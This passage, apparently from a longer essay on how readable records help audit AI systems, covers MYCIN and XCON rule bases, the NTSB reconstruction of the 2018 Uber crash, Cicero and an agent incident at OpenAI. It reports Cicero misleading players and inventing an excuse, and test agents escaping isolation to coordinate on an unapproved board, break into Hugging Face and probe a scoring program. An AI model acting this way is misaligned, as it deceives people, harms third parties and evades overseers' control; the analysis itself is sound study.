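One gap was the order of MYCIN's questions. The program tried its rules in numerical order, and the numbers reflected only when someone had entered them. For bacterial meningitis, it considered alcoholism (rule 535) before steroids (rule 543), so a student might conclude that alcoholism is the more important risk.

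The people who wrote MYCIN's rules usually ordered the conditions within a rule so that the program would establish that there was an infection, then that it was meningitis, then that bacteria were causing it. This strategy of working from the general to the specific is sensible, but they hadn't recorded it in the program, so MYCIN could not explain it. A reader had to reconstruct it by drawing diagrams of how the rules called each other.

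Some conditions and numbers in the rules were also easy to misread. The alcoholism rule applies only to patients over 17 so that the program doesn't ask whether a child drinks, but the condition looks like medical evidence about age. The steroids rule gives the bacterium *E. coli* a certainty of 0.4. Clancey explains that such numbers generally combined how likely a cause was with how important it was to consider when choosing treatment, but a reader would naturally take them for probabilities. An auditor who compared them with infection statistics could have reported an error where there was none.

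Another rule forbids tetracycline, an antibiotic, for children under eight. The rule doesn't include the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. Someone who doesn't know this can't tell when to break the rule, as a doctor may need to do for a child with a life-threatening infection. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that in April 1975, three months after joining the project, he wrote an essay about why this one rule was so hard to understand.

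Clancey also changed his mind about what the missing reasons would have provided. In the 1970s the researchers saw an explanation as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. By 1993 he regarded it as a rationale that someone supplies afterwards, which doesn't prove the rule right but helps later readers interpret and improve it. That seems the right standard for the bank too. A note explaining why "job stability" counts six years in a post as "high" wouldn't show that the threshold is good, but without it nobody would know what to check.

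MYCIN also had a label that drifted from its meaning, much as earlier sections described in trained networks. Its concept of "significance" came to cover both evidence of an infection and the absence of contamination in a laboratory culture. Clancey notes that a vague rule can still give correct results as long as whoever wrote it linked the data to the right conclusion. People wrote these rules by hand, without end-task training, and good performance still gave them little reason to keep the meanings precise.

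When Clancey's group reorganised the rules for a successor, NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the parts were for. Clancey (1981) had already reported in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* that other people found the rules difficult to modify. Understanding the readable rules therefore still depended partly on the knowledge of a few people, who would eventually leave.

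### XCON and the work of keeping rules up to date

In 1981, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) deployed XCON, then called R1, to work out how to put together the orders customers made from a large number of computer parts. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95–98%, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of lecture notes from Middlesex University. The notes also put the savings at $25 million a year.

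As XCON grew, it became harder to change, though it still performed satisfactorily. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that it had reached 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. DEC designed a new rule language, RIME, in which to write its successor. Wright (1993) calls the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid the most serious drawback to emerge after deployment. DEC couldn't avoid most of this effort, because it estimated that 40–50% of the underlying product knowledge changed each year.

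An engineer could read any one of these rules in a minute or so, but to change it safely she also had to know which other rules relied on its result. XCON's rules communicated through a shared working memory, where the program assembled the specification, so a rule's text didn't list the rules that would react to it. With 6,200 rules there are about 19 million pairs that might interact, though most of them surely didn't. Yen, Juang and MacGregor note in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* that developers of large rule bases usually don't specify what function a rule performs, which makes the rule hard to understand and modify.

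In an essay for MIRI, Muehlhauser asked whether logical systems would stay transparent at 100,000 rules. XCON became difficult to maintain at about a sixteenth of that size, though the rules behind a single order may have remained easy to follow. Similarly, a bank's auditor could be able to explain each refusal while its engineers are afraid to change the income module.

### The Uber crash, second by second

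On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, could reconstruct the software's behaviour almost step by step because the car had recorded what the software's stages passed to each other. The account below follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

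The first stage combined data from radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). It tracked each object and labelled it "vehicle", "pedestrian", "bicycle" or "other". The next stage predicted where the object would go, using its earlier positions and a goal that depended on the label. For example, it normally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. A planning stage then adjusted the car's speed and steering to avoid any predicted path that crossed its own.

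Two features of the prediction stage mattered. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the object's label changed.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
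| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

Herzberg was walking from left to right across the road. The sensors detected her position for more than five seconds, and a few consecutive positions would have shown her direction. But the software discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her label. When it kept a label long enough to make a prediction, it assumed that the vehicle or bicycle it had identified would continue straight in its lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Even that label might not have been enough, since the software did not assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could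 predict such a crossing only from their movements, and only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

At 1.5 seconds, the planning stage treated her as a stationary object that stuck out slightly into the lane, and planned to pass on the right, the side she was walking towards. Three-tenths of a second later there was no longer room to pass, and the software recognised an emergency.

It then did nothing for a second. Uber had added this delay to keep the car from braking violently when the software detected hazards that weren't there. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid the collision within the software's braking limits. Uber had designed the car to sound an alarm and slow down gradually in that situation,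 rather than brake as hard as it could to soften the impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

No stage had broken down in the ordinary sense, and the software reported no fault during the trip. A system will sometimes mislabel a person with a bicycle at night. Discarding old positions might do little harm if labels rarely changed, and a one-second delay might be safe if the earlier stages gave enough warning, but the combination left no time to avoid the crash. A benchmark that requires identifying a single decisive step would fit this crash badly, because changing any of several design choices might have prevented it.

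The interaction explains why the software failed to stop the car, but the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. She had been looking at her phone. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

### What the record allowed, and when

Even a readable record of less than six seconds needs interpretation, and the NTSB's two reports on the crash described it slightly differently. Fortune (2018) covered the preliminary report on 24 May, about two months after the crash. In that report, the software labelled an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and recognised the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact. In the final report, which the NTSB adopted 20 months after the crash, the first label was "vehicle", the labels switched back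 and forth many times, and the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact.

Uber had to supply the data and a playback of what the sensors had detected. The investigators could check Uber's data on how the car had moved against recorders that Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had installed, and the two agreed. Volvo's recorders had no data on labels or predicted paths, so the investigators depended on Uber for those.

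Because of the reconstruction, Uber made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, added crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians anywhere, and removed the one-second delay. It then simulated the crash with newer software, which labelled Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The simulation was Uber's own, and it tested the changes together, so it doesn't show which of them would have been sufficient. Still, it's hard to imagine engineers working out so directly from a single network's steering commands that the software should keep an object's earlier positions.

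None of this helped prevent the crash. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. The rule that discarded old positions had been readable in the software all along. The record didn't help the operator either, because the tablet beside her showed the route and the car's movement but not the switching labels. This probably made no difference that night, since she was looking elsewhere, but a trace that exists only in a log can't help someone who has to intervene within seconds.

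### Driving software since then

Many developers have since moved towards jointly trained networks, partly because separate stages can lose information, as in the extreme case of Herzberg's earlier positions. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents UniAD, an influential research system of this kind. It still has modules for tracking objects, mapping the road, forecasting movement, predicting which space will be occupied, and planning. But the modules mostly pass each other lists of numbers, and the developers train them together after a first phase that covers only tracking and mapping.

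People can still read tracks, maps and forecasts from UniAD, because training scores each of these outputs against correct answers. This is a safeguard that training only on the end task lacks. However, the planner works from lists of numbers rather than these readable outputs, so a correct forecast doesn't establish that the planner used it. The exception is the predicted occupied space, which UniAD uses directly while driving to push the planned path away from likely collisions, so an error in it would have a visible effect.

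Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, described a similar compromise in December 2025 in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. The components of its driving model exchange learned numbers and are trained together. The model also produces structured outputs, such as objects and parts of the road layout, which Waymo uses to check the system's behaviour and run simulations. After a crash, an investigator could learn from these outputs whether the model had detected a pedestrian. To learn whether the detection affected the steering, she would have to rerun the scene with the pedestrian moved or removed, as researchers do with concept models.

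### Cicero's intended moves

In Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, the human-readable output was a plan made up of intended moves, which anyone who knows the game can read. Diplomacy's seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. A planning module chose moves for Cicero and suggested moves for the player it was talking to, and a language model then wrote messages to fit them. In 2022 Meta reported that Cicero had scored more than twice the average of its human opponents across 40 online games.

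Meta's researchers also wrote that controlling the messages through the planner had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. One of them added that Cicero would never intentionally backstab another player, because its messages matched the moves it was planning at the time, although it sometimes changed its plans.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in *AI deception* (2024), using records of the games. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move against England. It then promised to help England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and once England trusted this promise, it told Germany that it was ready to attack. In another game, Cicero was offline for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

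The intended moves can settle only some of these disputes. If Cicero promised to leave a province alone and later attacked it, a reader could look up the plan behind the promise for evidence of whether Cicero lied or changed its plan later. But an offer to help if somebody else invades is not a move for the current turn, so it could mislead England without contradicting any intended move. The intended moves also can't account for the invented girlfriend, because they cover only what Cicero planned to do on the board. The language model was free to add whatever made a message sound natural.

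Meta's defence also depends on a narrow idea of honesty. A promise that matches the current plan is honest in one sense, but the other player can't rely on it if the planner changes the plan as soon as a better move comes up. The intended moves were probably faithful reports of the plan, but they couldn't show how long it would last, which the other players needed to know.

### 70,000 messages from agents at OpenAI

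A readable record can also arise unplanned, in a system that was not designed to be modular and transparent. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved.

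The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. On the 20th, OpenAI found that its own agents were likely responsible. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation the same day. The messages were human-readable during the attack, but they didn't lead OpenAI to stop it.

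The record was more useful afterwards. METR estimated that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack, and concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. A list of network connections would hardly have distinguished these two aims, so METR must have relied partly on what the agents wrote. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better wouldn't remove the agents' interest in the scoring.

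METR is right to word its findings cautiously. Conclusions about purpose rest largely on what the agents wrote, and experiments have found that language models' written reasoning sometimes leaves out what swayed the answer. The hundreds of agents also may not have shared a single purpose. The volume of records is another obstacle, since a person spending one minute per item and working 40 hours a week would need about 29 weeks to go through 70,000 messages and files. Investigators in such a case therefore have to rely on samples or on software that does some of the reading.

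### When each company holds a part of the trace

Uber could give the NTSB a log running from the first label to the final alarm, and OpenAI ran all the agents in its tests. Many products have no single owner. A company may rent a language model from one supplier, run it on another's servers, add a safety filter from a third and connect its own customer database. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* describes the result as a chain in which each party typically sees and controls only its own part, and usually nobody can observe all the components and their interactions.

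Its main example is an invented chatbot that offers employees mental health support. A user writes that she feels overwhelmed. The system adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights from a company database, and an outside service classifies her as in crisis based on this material. As a result, a language model writes a reply suited to an emergency, and the system files a formal report with her employer. Each component's output is defensible given its input. The employee sees the reply, the outside service's provider sees one request and one result, and the language model's developer may see nothing.

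As in the Uber crash, each stage reacted reasonably to a label that was wrong or too strong. But here an investigator would have to ask several companies for their logs and match the entries from the same conversation, which would work only if all of them had kept the data. No agency like the NTSB exists to do this for a chatbot. The example is hypothetical, and the paper doesn't report how often such cases occur or how often audits fail because of them.

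Publishing the language model's parameters would solve only part of the problem, since the filters, databases and instructions around it can remain hidden. The number of modules a system appears to have also depends on who is looking. The company that runs a content filter sees a model, further filters and a queue for human review, where an outside auditor sees one component with one verdict. A trace that looks complete to the bank may therefore have a single line where a supplier's own record has dozens.

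The division also affects who can fix a fault. Suppose the bank buys its income module from a supplier that runs it on a rented language model. After the model's developer updates the model, the module starts to report incomes that are too low for one type of payslip. The bank sees only the wrong figures, the supplier sees that its own code hasn't changed, and the developer doesn't know anyone is using its model to read payslips. The auditor can still correct the figure for the applicant who complained, but she can't find the cause without records from the supplier and the developer, who may have no duty to share them.

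Agents that choose their own tools make this harder because the chain is not fixed in advance. An agent might look for a suitable service while it works and pick a different one the next day. The bank would then need a record of which company's service handled each application before it could ask for the rest of the trace.

Modules from different companies can also conflict with each other. The Volvo in Tempe had its own emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber's software switched it off while driving the car, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three, but the simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might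 have done worse. According to the NTSB, the Volvo module that records emergency braking activity held no data from the trip because the system was off.
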